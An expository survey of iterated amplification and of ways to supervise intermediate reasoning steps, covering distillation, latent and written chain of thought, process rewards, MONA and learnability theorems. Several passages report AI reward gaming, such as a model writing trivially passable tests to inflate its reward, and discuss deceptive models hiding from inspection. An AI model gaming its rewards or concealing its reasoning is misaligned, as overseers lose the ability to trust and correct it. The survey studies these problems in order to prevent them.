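# Supervising Intermediate Reasoning Steps in Amplification-Style Training

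## How amplification training works and which parts of it can be supervised

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), trains a machine-learning model to answer questions that its trainers can neither answer nor reliably grade. It assumes that someone who cannot answer a hard question can often still split it into easier ones, give those to an assistant, and combine the answers. The assistant is the current version of the model, which then trains on the combined answers, improves a little, and assists with harder questions in the next round. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and tested it on five toy problems, where the model learned almost as fast as it did with ordinary training on the correct answers.

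Each round also produces a record of sub-questions and sub-answers. The model in the 2018 design never trains on that record, but it could. The open questions are whether the steps would give the model a better signal to learn from, and whether they would stop it from finding a more efficient route to the answer than the one its trainers took.

### Training signals

Training adjusts the weights of a neural network, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that its outputs get better by some measure. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), an introduction for general readers, calls that measure the "training signal". In supervised learning the signal is a label, the output the model should give for a particular input, and training makes that output more probable. In reinforcement learning the model produces an output and receives a reward,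 a number that reflects how good the output was, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. A label that picks one answer out of 64 carries up to six bits of information, while a reward that records only "right" or "wrong" carries at most one.

For some tasks, a training signal is easy to get. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. The design of a transit system is harder to judge because its consequences take years to appear and no single person can weigh all the details. Amplification targets tasks like this, provided people can break them up and do the smallest pieces themselves.

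### The training loop

The overseer, H in the paper's notation, is the party that splits questions. Christiano and colleagues have a human expert in mind, though in their experiments a hand-written program played the part. The learner, X, is the model in training. H and several copies of X together make up a larger system, Amplify^H(X). To answer a question Q, H poses a sub-question Q₁, gets X's answer A₁, looks at it, poses Q₂, and carries on for a fixed number k of sub-questions before giving a final answer A. The transcript of the whole process is

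$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_k, A_k, A).$$

Human time is expensive, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. It predicts which sub-question H would ask next and which final answer H would give once the sub-answers are in. That is a smaller job than answering whole questions and should take much less data. The job never quite finishes, though: X keeps changing, and H′ has to cope with the sub-answers X gives now. Four processes run in parallel:

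1. Sample a question, let H answer it with X's help, and store the transcript.
2. Train H′ to predict H's decisions in the stored transcripts.
3. Sample more questions, let H′ answer them with X's help, and record only the pairs (Q, A).
4. Train X on those pairs by supervised learning.

The last process is distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains as training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". In amplification, the teacher is the overseer plus copies of the student, and it is more powerful because it takes longer. The student has to produce in one call (one run of the model on one question) what the teacher needed several calls to produce. This step leaves out the sub-questions and sub-answers; Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training".

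Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, use long multiplication to illustrate how amplification training saves computation. To find 384 × 19, an overseer can ask for 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, then keep splitting those problems down to single digits. Running this scheme in full may need a number of calls that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Training instead adds one layer of splitting per round, on top of a learner that already handles the layer below in a single call. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, since a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call even from correct answers, and in general nothing guarantees that a single call can do the work of an exponential tree of calls. When the tree does grow exponentially, a fixed-size network cannot reproduce every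 call in it, so distillation works only if the learner finds a shorter method, exact or approximate.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, has the same structure, and Ajeya Cotra builds her explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* on the comparison. The program's network suggests moves, a tree search uses the network many times to find better ones, and the network then trains to predict what the search would choose. The rules of Go determine who wins, but in amplification nothing outside the loop defines a good answer. What counts as good depends on how the overseer splits questions and combines answers.

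At first X answers at random, so its sub-answers are useless to H, but H can answer a few very easy questions unaided. X learns to copy those answers. With X's reliable help on the easiest questions, H can then answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those too.

### A worked example: the thirteenth power of a permutation

One of the five toy problems is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ of 64 elements is a rule that sends each element to some element, with no two going to the same place. Applying the rule k times to an element x gives σᵏ(x), the "k-th power" of σ applied to x. The learner receives the whole permutation and a question such as "What is σ¹³(x)?" The overseer works with two identities:

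$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

It may also look up a single application, σ(x). Christiano and colleagues call this a primitive question, and the correct answer is available immediately, without calling X.

Suppose that σ sends 7 to 12, 12 to 31, 31 to 4, 4 to 50, and 50 back to 7, and that the question is σ¹³(7). Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the overseer asks X for the sixth power of 7 and gets 12. It asks X for the sixth power of 12 and gets 31. Then it looks up where σ sends 31, which is 4, and gives that as its answer. The transcript reads:

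$$\tau = \big(\sigma^{13}(7)?,\;\; \sigma^{6}(7)?,\; 12,\;\; \sigma^{6}(12)?,\; 31,\;\; \sigma(31)?,\; 4,\;\; 4\big)$$

Distillation keeps the question σ¹³(7) and the answer 4. The numbers 12 and 31 disappear.

X produced both of those numbers, so either may be wrong. If X gets sixth powers right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, both sub-answers are right only about 90% of the time, and the final answer is right hardly more often than that. The labels in amplification are therefore noisier than in ordinary supervised learning, and a sub-answer in the transcript is more likely to be right than the final answer that depends on it.

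The overseer's method also saves no lookups when fully expanded. Each σ⁶ becomes two applications of σ³, and each σ³ becomes three lookups, so computing σ¹³ takes thirteen lookups, the same number as following the permutation one step at a time. Splitting the problem helps here only because X has already learned to answer the halves in one call.

A cheaper method exists, and the overseer never uses it. The element 7 lies on a cycle of length 5, so every five steps lead back to 7. Thirteen steps are two full laps plus three, hence

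$$\sigma^{13}(7) = \sigma^{3}(7) = 4.$$

Finding the length of the cycle takes five lookups, and the third gives the answer. In a random permutation of 64 elements, the cycle through a given element is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 64. The trick saves work when the cycle is shorter than the power, which is true of 12 of the 64 lengths for a thirteenth power and 62 of them for a sixty-third. The learner can also exploit the trick more easily than the overseer, because it takes in the entire permutation before answering, while the overseer sees one fact at a time.

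The cycle trick illustrates a more efficient method, but it was not observed in the trained network. Christiano and colleagues expected the learner's procedure to differ from the overseer's and thought this freedom mattered. In their experiments, they measured the accuracy of the network's answers but did not examine how it computed them.

### Four kinds of intermediate supervision

"Supervising the steps" can mean at least four different things, and they ask very different things of the learner once training is over.

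| Kind of supervision | Training signal in the example | What the learner does at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sub-questions | σ⁶(7) as a question of its own, with the label 12 | Gives the answer in one call |
| Written steps | The text "σ⁶(7) = 12, σ⁶(12) = 31, σ(31) = 4", then the answer 4 | Writes the steps, then the answer |
| Step-encoding activations | The answer 4, plus a penalty unless 12 and 31 can be read from the network's activations | Computes the activations, writes only the answer |
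| Step rewards | A score for each step that the learner writes | Writes steps of its own, then the answer |

Training on separate sub-questions requires labels other than X's own answers. The 12 in the pair "σ⁶(7), 12" is X's output, and training X to repeat it teaches X almost nothing. A useful label has to come from amplifying σ⁶(7) in turn. The 2018 experiments did this without using the transcripts. Christiano and colleagues chose a distribution of questions in which every sub-question of a likely question was itself reasonably likely to come up. The original method therefore supervises sub-questions in a weak sense, though nothing in the data links σ⁶(7) to σ¹³(7).

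This constrains the learner very little, since any method that gives correct answers passes. That includes the cycle trick, which finds σ⁶(7) in one step because 7 is on a cycle of length 5, so σ⁶(7) = σ(7). The drawback is that the network uses some of its limited capacity on questions that matter only because the overseer happened to ask them.

Training a model to write out its steps constrains it more than training on answers alone, because it determines which intermediate results the model writes, though not how the network computes them. Evans and colleagues suggested a version for school mathematics in which a model is trained to output both the decomposition and the answer. Language models now routinely do something similar when they write out a "chain of thought", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the intermediate explanations a system goes through while solving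 a problem. If the target text for σ¹³(7) includes the intermediate results 12 and 31, a learner that goes straight to 4 is correct but still scores badly. The network could still work out 12, 31 and 4 by the cycle trick and then write them in the overseer's order.

Writing out the steps takes time whenever the learner is used, because a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) timed a model with three billion parameters on grade-school word problems. It took 339 milliseconds per problem when the steps were terse arithmetic and 964 milliseconds when they were full sentences.

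A learner can avoid writing out its steps as text if its activations, the numbers passing through the network as it computes, carry the steps instead. This is called latent reasoning, and its steps can also be supervised. In *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the network runs for a fixed number of extra positions before it answers, and each position yields a vector of activations. During training, a second network, the auxiliary decoder, tries to reproduce the text of step k from the vector for that step. The decoder's errors are propagated back into the first network, which changes the vectors it produces. The decoder is discarded after training. *SIM-CoT* contrasts this method with two coarser ways to supervise latent reasoning, one that supervises only the final answer and one that supervises the reasoning trajectory as a whole without specifying which vector should hold which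 step.

Fan and colleagues do without the decoder. Their network passes over six blocks of positions repeatedly, and after the last pass each position has to predict one token of the written solution through the same output layer that produces the answer. The training objective adds two losses, where a loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}.$$

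The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises activations that fail to match the steps, and λ sets the balance between them. At test time, the steps are not decoded from the activations. The reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds and the model got 70.0% of problems correct, compared with 339 milliseconds and 71.5% for the model that wrote its steps.

Fan and colleagues tested how tightly this holds the network to the steps in the training data. They looked for problems with a second valid solution that the training data had not included, and checked whether numbers found only in that solution also appeared in the activations. Of these numbers, 64% ranked among the top five candidates at some position. The numbers from the reference solution still dominated by a wide margin, so the network is strongly but not completely tied to the training steps. A readout of this kind can show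 that the activations contain 12, but not whether the network uses it to reach 4.

Step rewards belong to reinforcement learning, and here the learner has no fixed text to copy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, sets the two kinds of reward side by side. An outcome reward depends only on whether a checker accepts the final answer. A process reward gives each of the learner's T steps a score of its own, r₁ for the first step and so on, and adds the scores up:

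$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker accepts the answer} \\ 0 & \text{if not} \end{cases} \qquad\quad R_{\text{process}} = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T.$$

Suppose the learner writes σ⁶(7) = 12, then wrongly writes σ⁶(12) = 4, and so finishes with σ(4) = 50. The outcome reward is zero, which doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. A process reward can penalize the second step without penalizing the first or third. The main advantage of rewarding steps is that it eases this problem of credit assignment.

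How much step rewards constrain the learner depends on the judge. The judge scores each step based on the question and what the learner has written so far. A judge that checks only whether a step is true will accept "7 lies on a cycle of length 5, and 13 leaves remainder 3", while one that looks for the overseer's decomposition will give it a lower score. The judge is usually a trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two kinds of reward, notes that such judges can be biased or badly calibrated, and that a learner can find ways to get high scores from them without reasoning well. At test time the learner still writes out its steps, using the same compute per token as any other chain of thought.

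### Why a better signal and a tighter constraint can come apart

The two-part loss makes the distinction between a better signal and a constrained learner fairly precise. Many settings of a network's weights give correct answers, and adding the step term leaves only those that also produce the right steps, as defined by the chosen kind of supervision. The signal is better if training reaches a good setting with fewer examples or less computation, or reaches one when it otherwise wouldn't. How constrained the learner is depends on which settings the step term rules out, and in particular on whether it rules out networks that use a method that needs less computation.

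Training on separate sub-questions may speed up learning, because sixth powers are easier than thirteenth powers, and it rules out no correct method, because every correct method handles both. Written steps provide more information per example, up to eighteen bits for the three results 12, 31 and 4, compared with six for the answer alone, but they rule out short replies. Training activations to encode the steps falls somewhere between these two approaches. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the same architecture reached 63.3% when trained on answers only and 70.0% with the step term, so the steps improved the training signal, while using activations left some room for solutions that nobody had taught.

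Supervising a step can also constrain the learner without helping it, as in this example based on the 2018 tasks. To find the shortest path between two points in a graph, the overseer sometimes asks for a random neighbour of the starting point, and the reply goes into the transcript like any other sub-answer. No learner can predict a random draw, so training it to reproduce that reply would add a label and tie the learner to the overseer's way of searching without teaching it anything about where the shortest path runs.

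## Arguments for and against supervising the steps

### The case for throwing the steps away

The argument for discarding the decomposition is that, although people can often split an interesting problem into parts, solving the parts independently can take much more work than solving the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted a learner that "might end up solving the task in a totally different way" from the overseer.

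Wildcard search, another of their toy tasks, shows roughly how much more. A function assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits, and the learner has to add up its values over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star stands for either digit. The overseer replaces the first star with a 0 and asks for that sum, does the same with a 1, and adds the two. For a pattern of six stars, the full tree contains 127 questions, 64 of them lookups. But the learner's input lists only the strings with non-zero values, and the easiest version of the task has eight of these. A learner can check those eight strings and add the values of the ones that match, without ever computing the two partial sums that the overseer's method depends on.

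The decomposition can be this wasteful because it only has to produce answers somewhat better than the learner's own. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of the learner working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the joint answer is still worth training on. In their realistic example, an overseer choosing between two designs for a transit system asks copies of the learner to compare usefulness and cost and to look for risks. Those questions split further, down to average waiting times and the price of similar construction projects. A copy that has read the answers to these questions should judge the designs better than one that hasn't, and training exploits that difference.

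Together, these claims are reasons not to train a learner to copy the decomposition. An overseer can produce good labels with a clumsy method, but a learner that has to reproduce the method will be clumsy too. The argument assumes that training on answers alone can find a better method. If it can't, the freedom to find a shortcut has no value. In the toy tasks, answer-only training did find accurate methods, though ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples to do so.

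### The case for steps that a person can check

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) argues instead for supervising the steps. It comes from Ought, the research organisation that built Elicit, an AI assistant for reading scientific literature. The paper distinguishes process-based systems, which follow a decomposition that people understand and are supervised on each step, from outcome-based systems, which are trained end to end to produce good final results. Most real systems fall between the two.

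One argument for supervising the steps is that real-world outcomes are often unavailable. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, rather than because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Long-range forecasts and policy decisions also have to be judged before their outcomes are known. This is a good reason to use decomposition, but it doesn't favour keeping the steps, since the 2018 learner trains on the overseer's answers and doesn't wait for real-world results either.

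The risk of gaming is a stronger argument for supervising the steps. Ought expects a capable system trained on results to raise its scores by whatever means is easiest, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Such a strategy is harder to hide if people understand what each component does and why it is there. The danger is smaller when a learner copies answers than when it earns reward for them, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use reward.

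Visible steps also make errors easier to locate. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought's developers start with a crude decomposition, run it on papers for which they know the right answers, check the record of every call to the language model to find the one that went wrong, and refine that part. If the program misreports the placebo in a clinical trial, for example, the record shows whether the model picked the wrong section of the paper or misread the right one, which need different repairs. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on the placebo task, from 53% to 70% on judging whether participants had stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.

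These gains came from developers rewriting a program. They trained no network on the steps and had the correct answers throughout, and the finished program still runs every step each time someone uses it. The result supports the claim that people can find and fix errors in visible steps, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights, benefits in the same way. A measurement that Reppert and colleagues cite should also lower expectations. When language models answered every sub-question of a compound question correctly, they still got the compound question wrong about 40% of the time. After distillation, the learner has to combine the sub-answers on its own, and training on correct sub-answers doesn't teach it how to do that.

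Ought, which advocates process-based systems, grants that on any single metric one could almost always do better by starting with a meaningful decomposition and then tuning all the parts together for the final result. After this tuning, the parts no longer have their original meanings. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a component that looks like a model of the world, but it is trained jointly with the rest to win games, so it need not represent the world in any way a person would recognise. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and abandoned them for end-to-end training. Reppert and colleagues, who also advocate process-based systems, expect that without better tools outcome-based training will "eventually crush process supervision" on performance.

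Ought hopes that process-based systems could protect themselves by having one component block any change that makes another component's role less clear. A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone would keep this safeguard once an end-to-end version scored higher, and suggested that lower cost was a more mundane advantage. A robot arm built from a general vision network and a general control network may be cheaper than one trained end to end, because many other products can share the cost of both networks. Sharing the networks would preserve the boundary between them, but not any particular steps inside them.

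### What happens between the steps

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, questions whether supervising steps amounts to supervising a process. He imagines an AI whose job is to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. The AI thinks, prints its next step, carries it out, and repeats, while a supervisor audits some of the printouts. Byrnes calls the label "process-based" almost a shell game because each printout, though it looks like part of a process, is the outcome of computation that nobody has seen.

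The same is true of a learner that writes "σ⁶(7) = 12". How much supervision constrains such a learner depends on how much it computes between supervised results. Byrnes reads Ought's proposal as an attempt to keep those stretches of computation short. In the version he analyses at length, which he takes from Holden Karnofsky, the AI may think for hours in ways no one can follow, provided that it cannot act on the outside world in the meantime and that each training update reaches back only as far as the previous step. Neither approach satisfies him. If the stretches are very short, he stops worrying that the AI will form a dangerous plan, but he doubts that it could get much done.

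The rule about training updates makes a large difference. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, show why with a language model that first writes tests for a piece of software and then writes the software. It received a reward at each step, and the reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning still produced a bad strategy over two steps: the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, and then collected an easy reward for its code. Scoring the steps didn't prevent this, because the training credited the first step with the reward for the second. Their alternative changes what counts towards the choice of step *i*:

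$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \cdots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. (The ordinary sum may also give later rewards less weight.) The forecast must not draw on what happened afterwards, so training favours a plan that spans several steps only if the overseer expects it to work.

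Scoring each step can show the learner where it went wrong and still leave it free to discover long strategies that nobody taught it. Cutting off rewards from later steps makes the learner rely on the overseer's foresight instead. MONA applies this limit only across steps, and adds no restriction on the computation within a step.

### The competitiveness argument

An overseer that insists on steps it understands limits what its AI can do. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse. Christiano says that refusing as a matter of policy means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do."

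Christiano has set out the reasoning behind this in more detail:

1. Gradient descent on a large amount of data gives the learner knowledge of regularities that nobody has written down.
2. Some actions work because of those regularities. It may be easy to observe that they work and very hard to find out why.
3. An overseer that approves only what it understands gives such actions low scores, so the learner has no incentive to use what it knows.
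4. A competitor that trains on results keeps the actions and ends up with the more capable system.

Christiano argues that amplifying the overseer until it understands an action may take until the learner is much more capable, and by then the learner will have found other actions whose rationale is even harder to understand. Asking the learner to explain itself has limited value, because an explanation can make a bad action look good, and because knowledge absorbed from complicated patterns in data may not fit into an explanation. The overseer could also approve an action simply because similar ones have worked before. People often reason this way, and an overseer that never did would give up a lot. But the overseer would then be relying on results again, and the learner might know why an action only appeared to work.

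Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can make a learner miss good strategies. They give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A learner under MONA would have had no incentive to find it unless the overseer saw its value in advance. Because of this drawback, and because today's systems can do only limited harm, they don't recommend using the method on them. They also point out that move 37 could be trusted because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward is only roughly right, an incomprehensible strategy may score well because it is brilliant or because it leads to situations where the reward is wrong, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Some of the high-scoring strategies that a cautious overseer gives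 up are therefore not actually good.

Byrnes thinks supervising the steps would limit an AI much more than this, even in work that needs no flash of genius. In one of his examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design cannot tell it from thousands of other sensible-sounding proposals, so training only on the auditor's approval doesn't teach the AI to prefer it. In another, the AI asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor cannot see whether the AI really is unsure, so approval can only reward requests for looking helpful. Byrnes suspects that such an AI might never accomplish anything significant. He is writing about future systems that learn by reinforcement roughly as a brain does, and warns that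 his conclusion may not apply to language models.

The competitiveness argument applies less to solutions like the cycle trick, which is easy to verify once someone proposes it. Training on the overseer's own steps penalises every other written solution, including the trick, while judging the learner's steps penalises only solutions the overseer cannot assess. Christiano's argument concerns the smaller loss from judging the learner's steps, which grows as the learner comes to know more than the overseer.

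The loss also grows when supervision moves from finished proposals to the thinking behind them. In *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes considers an AI in which a learned imitation of the human supervisor rates plans while the AI is still forming them. If the AI works on futuristic nanotechnology, the imitation would have to rate half-formed ideas whose terms it can't interpret. A supervisor who waits for finished proposals can at least look at results. Byrnes doesn't think amplification will solve this problem, because he doesn't expect its algorithms to work very well.

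### Judging codes that the overseer cannot read

Christiano has proposed a way for the overseer to supervise individual operations without being able to read what the learner operates on. The first step is compression, in which an encoder E turns an ordinary input x, such as a photograph, into a compact code, and a decoder D reconstructs the input from the code. The overseer judges how well D(E(x)) reconstructs x without looking at the code, and training improves both networks on that score while limiting the size of the code.

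Next, the learner has to do something with the code, for instance change the season in the photograph from winter to summer. Let f be the learner's operation, which takes a code z and returns a new one. The overseer can judge the change between two photographs, so it scores f by decoding both ends:

$$\text{score of } f \text{ on } z \;=\; L\big(D(z),\, D(f(z))\big),$$

where L is the overseer's judgement of the "before" and "after" pictures. An overseer that can make the change itself can also supply examples, by decoding z, changing the picture and encoding the result.

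The permutation task shows the advantage of this. Suppose the input is the table of σ with the element 7 marked, and the operation is "move the mark thirteen steps". If the encoder happens to store the permutation as a list of cycles, with 7, 12, 31, 4 and 50 next to each other in one cycle, the learner's f can divide 13 by 5, take the remainder and shift the mark three places. The overseer sees a table with 7 marked and then a table with 4 marked, and approves. The learner has used a method that takes less computation even though the step was fully supervised, because the supervision covered only the step's result.

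The scheme frees the learner from having to store or process information in the overseer's terms. But the overseer still decides which operations count as steps, and it must be able to judge each one from decoded inputs and outputs. An operation gets no credit if it has no counterpart in the overseer's terms and its usefulness shows only in the final answer. The encoder also brings back the competitiveness problem in another form, because it learns to drop details that the overseer doesn't expect to matter. If a faint pattern in the photographs predicts something useful but the overseer doesn't know this, a tight limit on the size of the code will tend to make the encoder drop the pattern.

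Decoding can also take too much work, because one symbol of an efficient code might need paragraphs of English to explain. Christiano proposes a series of codes, each built from the one before. The human and copies of the first learner work with messages of up to 1,000 simple pieces, and they train an encoder that compresses each message into one symbol of a new code. A second, more capable learner works directly in that code. The human and copies of the second learner then work with messages of up to 1,000 of these symbols and compress each message into one symbol of a second new code. A symbol of the second new code can unpack into a million of the original pieces, but no overseer has to unpack it that far, because each gets help from learners that already use the previous code.

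In the later rounds of amplification, the check no longer depends on the human's own understanding. It depends on the assumption that a team of weaker learners, coordinated by a human, can judge the work of the next, stronger learner. Oversight is then limited by what the amplified overseer understands rather than by what a person understands. That is a real gain, but only if amplification keeps the overseer ahead of the learner. Christiano himself called it completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic.

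### Knowledge that resists decomposition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that amplification can keep the overseer ahead on every subject. He asks how a large group of assistants would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that uses second derivatives (how quickly a slope changes) without calculating the full table of them. Each assistant works for one day, starts out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He argues that no everyday metaphor would explain the technique well enough for them to design it, so none of them would ever understand it.

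The group might still produce it by following rules that together make up a cleverer program. Yudkowsky compares this to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who speaks only English answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Inspectors could then confirm that every step applied a rule correctly without knowing what the whole computation was for. Labels on the steps might still help a network learn, but the safety case for them would be much weaker, because it depends on people understanding what the steps are doing.

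Christiano replied that he wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimisation. He said he wasn't inferring that the whole would be safe because its parts were. He expected that people who each had little time would still eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

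Yudkowsky also argues that exact imitation is harder than superior performance. A program that scholars could not tell apart from Shusaku, the nineteenth-century Go master, would be harder to build than one that could beat him. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but still needs pencil and paper to imitate one. He was writing about imitations of whole people, but the point also applies to steps, because a learner that must reproduce the overseer's intermediate results needs the ability to compute them on top of whatever it needs for the answer. Christiano agreed that his approach could not depend on perfect imitation. He also regarded even a tenfold slowdown as almost certainly fatal to a scheme like his. By that standard, the time it takes to write steps out matters, since full-sentence steps took about seven times as long as latent ones in the timings by Fan and colleagues.

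### Inspecting the learner instead of prescribing its steps

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a form of amplification that does not prescribe the learner's method. Each time training moves on to a new, stronger target, the human and the current model together examine the learner, using tools to inspect its internals and testing it on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. They look for deception and other signs of catastrophe, not departures from the decomposition, so a learner that had discovered the cycle trick would pass.

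An inspector of this kind doesn't need to follow every computation. Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property that rules out deception, such as choosing outputs by a fixed standard rather than by their consequences. Christiano requires more, though still not full understanding. The overseer has to know whatever the learner knows about how good an action is. Meeting this requirement would answer the competitiveness argument, because an overseer that could extract the relevant regularities from the network could approve actions that rely on them.

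Hubinger also describes a version in which the inspection feeds back into training. The learner is trained both to imitate the amplified human's answers and to lower the probability of catastrophe that the amplified human assigns after inspecting the learner's internals. This is also intermediate supervision, because the training signal depends on how the learner reaches its answer, but it forbids some kinds of computation without prescribing any.

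Both versions need networks that people can read well enough for the check to be meaningful, and a deceptive model might be better at hiding than the overseer is at detecting it. Another difficulty would remain however much the decomposition improved. The overseer is at least as strong as the targets the learner imitates, but the learner can become stronger than those targets by compressing what they do into less computation. Hubinger considers that compression necessary to keep the method's computing requirements manageable. Christiano and colleagues discarded the steps to protect the learner's freedom to compress in this way, but the more the learner uses that freedom, the harder it is for the overseer to inspect.

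## Mathematical results on when labelled steps make learning easier

Some tasks are nearly impossible to learn from final answers but easy to learn once every step is labelled. Several theorems make this precise, but they address different questions: whether a network can represent a solution, meaning that some setting of its weights computes it; how many examples are needed to distinguish that solution from the alternatives; and whether gradient descent finds it. The answers can differ for the same task. A small network can represent parity, the standard example in this field, and a few dozen examples determine it, yet gradient descent can fail completely to learn it.

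### Why gradient descent fails on parity

In a parity task, the learner reads a string of bits whose label depends on only some positions, and it isn't told which. The label is 1 if the bits in those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the positions are 1, 4, 6 and 7, the string 10110010 has the bits 1, 1, 0 and 1 there, so its label is 1.

A network with one hidden layer can represent the solution by adding up the relevant bits and passing the total through a zigzag function that alternates between 0 and 1.

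The task also doesn't need much data. For strings of 32 bits, 16 of which affect the label, there are 601,080,390 ways to choose the 16 positions. Any two choices give different labels on exactly half of all strings, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 40 examples, the chance that any wrong choice survives is below one in a thousand. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the right choice quickly.

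Gradient descent works differently. It moves each weight in whichever direction reduces the average error, and for parity that direction carries almost no information about which bits count. To see why, let S be the set of positions that count, and write the label as y_S(x) = +1 for even and −1 for odd. Let g(x) be the rate at which the network's output on x changes with one particular weight. If training minimises squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on S is the average of y_S(x)g(x) over all strings. Different parities are uncorrelated with one another, which limits all of these averages together:

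$$\sum_S \big(\mathbb{E}[y_S(x)\,g(x)]\big)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[g(x)^2].$$

Because 601 million candidates share one fixed total, the average for a typical S is at most about 1/24,500 of the size of g, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever bits count. The noise in an average over n examples shrinks only as 1/√n, so detecting a signal that small takes roughly 600 million examples.

The training data can also include the running parity, updated after each bit that counts. In the eight-bit example, it goes 1, 0, 0, 1. Each update combines two earlier values, the previous parity and one new bit. The 32-bit task then has 15 labels, which replace one infeasible search with 15 easy ones. For each label, the learner has to find the right pair among at most 46 earlier values, so there are at most 1,035 candidates. The same inequality now permits a typical correlation of about 1/32.

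*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) demonstrated the effect with pictures. Each input was a set of small images, each showing a line in one of two orientations, and the target was the parity of the orientations. Training on the final parity alone worked for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. Networks also trained on the label of each image learned the task in 2,500 steps. Recognising a line's orientation and computing the parity of two or three bits are both easy to learn separately.

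### A proof that step labels can rescue gradient descent

The 2017 work proved that gradient descent on the final answer needs exponentially many updates for such tasks. It also showed that step labels give the gradient a much better signal-to-noise ratio, but not that a network would then learn the task. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) showed that a network does learn such tasks when trained with step labels.

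They analysed an Elman network, a simple recurrent network that reads a sequence one entry at a time and updates an internal state. The sequence contains the d input bits, then the intermediate results, then the answer. During training the network receives the correct earlier results whatever it predicted, which is called teacher forcing. At test time it continues from its own predictions. Only the weights that update the internal state are trained, and the rest keep their random starting values.

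The main assumption is that every label depends on a small number N of earlier entries through a simple formula, namely the sign of a low-degree polynomial in a weighted sum of them. Wies and colleagues summarise the difficulty of the steps in a quantity φ, which grows polynomially with the length of the sequence but exponentially with N and with the degree of the polynomial. If the network is wide enough (polynomially wide is sufficient) and training runs for

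$$n > \tilde{O}\!\left(\left(\frac{\varphi + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\right)$$

updates, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on the final answer, averaged over the training run, is below ε. The symbol Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For parity, they combine the bits that count in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that N is 2 however long the string is, and φ grows only in proportion to d.

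Because the network continues from its own output, a mistake at one step can affect later ones. The final answer can be wrong only if some step was wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of fifteen steps fails once in a thousand times, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

The theorem applies to any function that a computer can compute in polynomial time, not only to parity. A circuit with polynomially many simple logic gates can compute any such function, and the network can learn the function if the training data include the output of every gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some of these functions, no polynomial-time algorithm that learns from answers alone can do even slightly better than guessing. This negative result is stronger than the one for parity, which Gaussian elimination can learn from answers alone.

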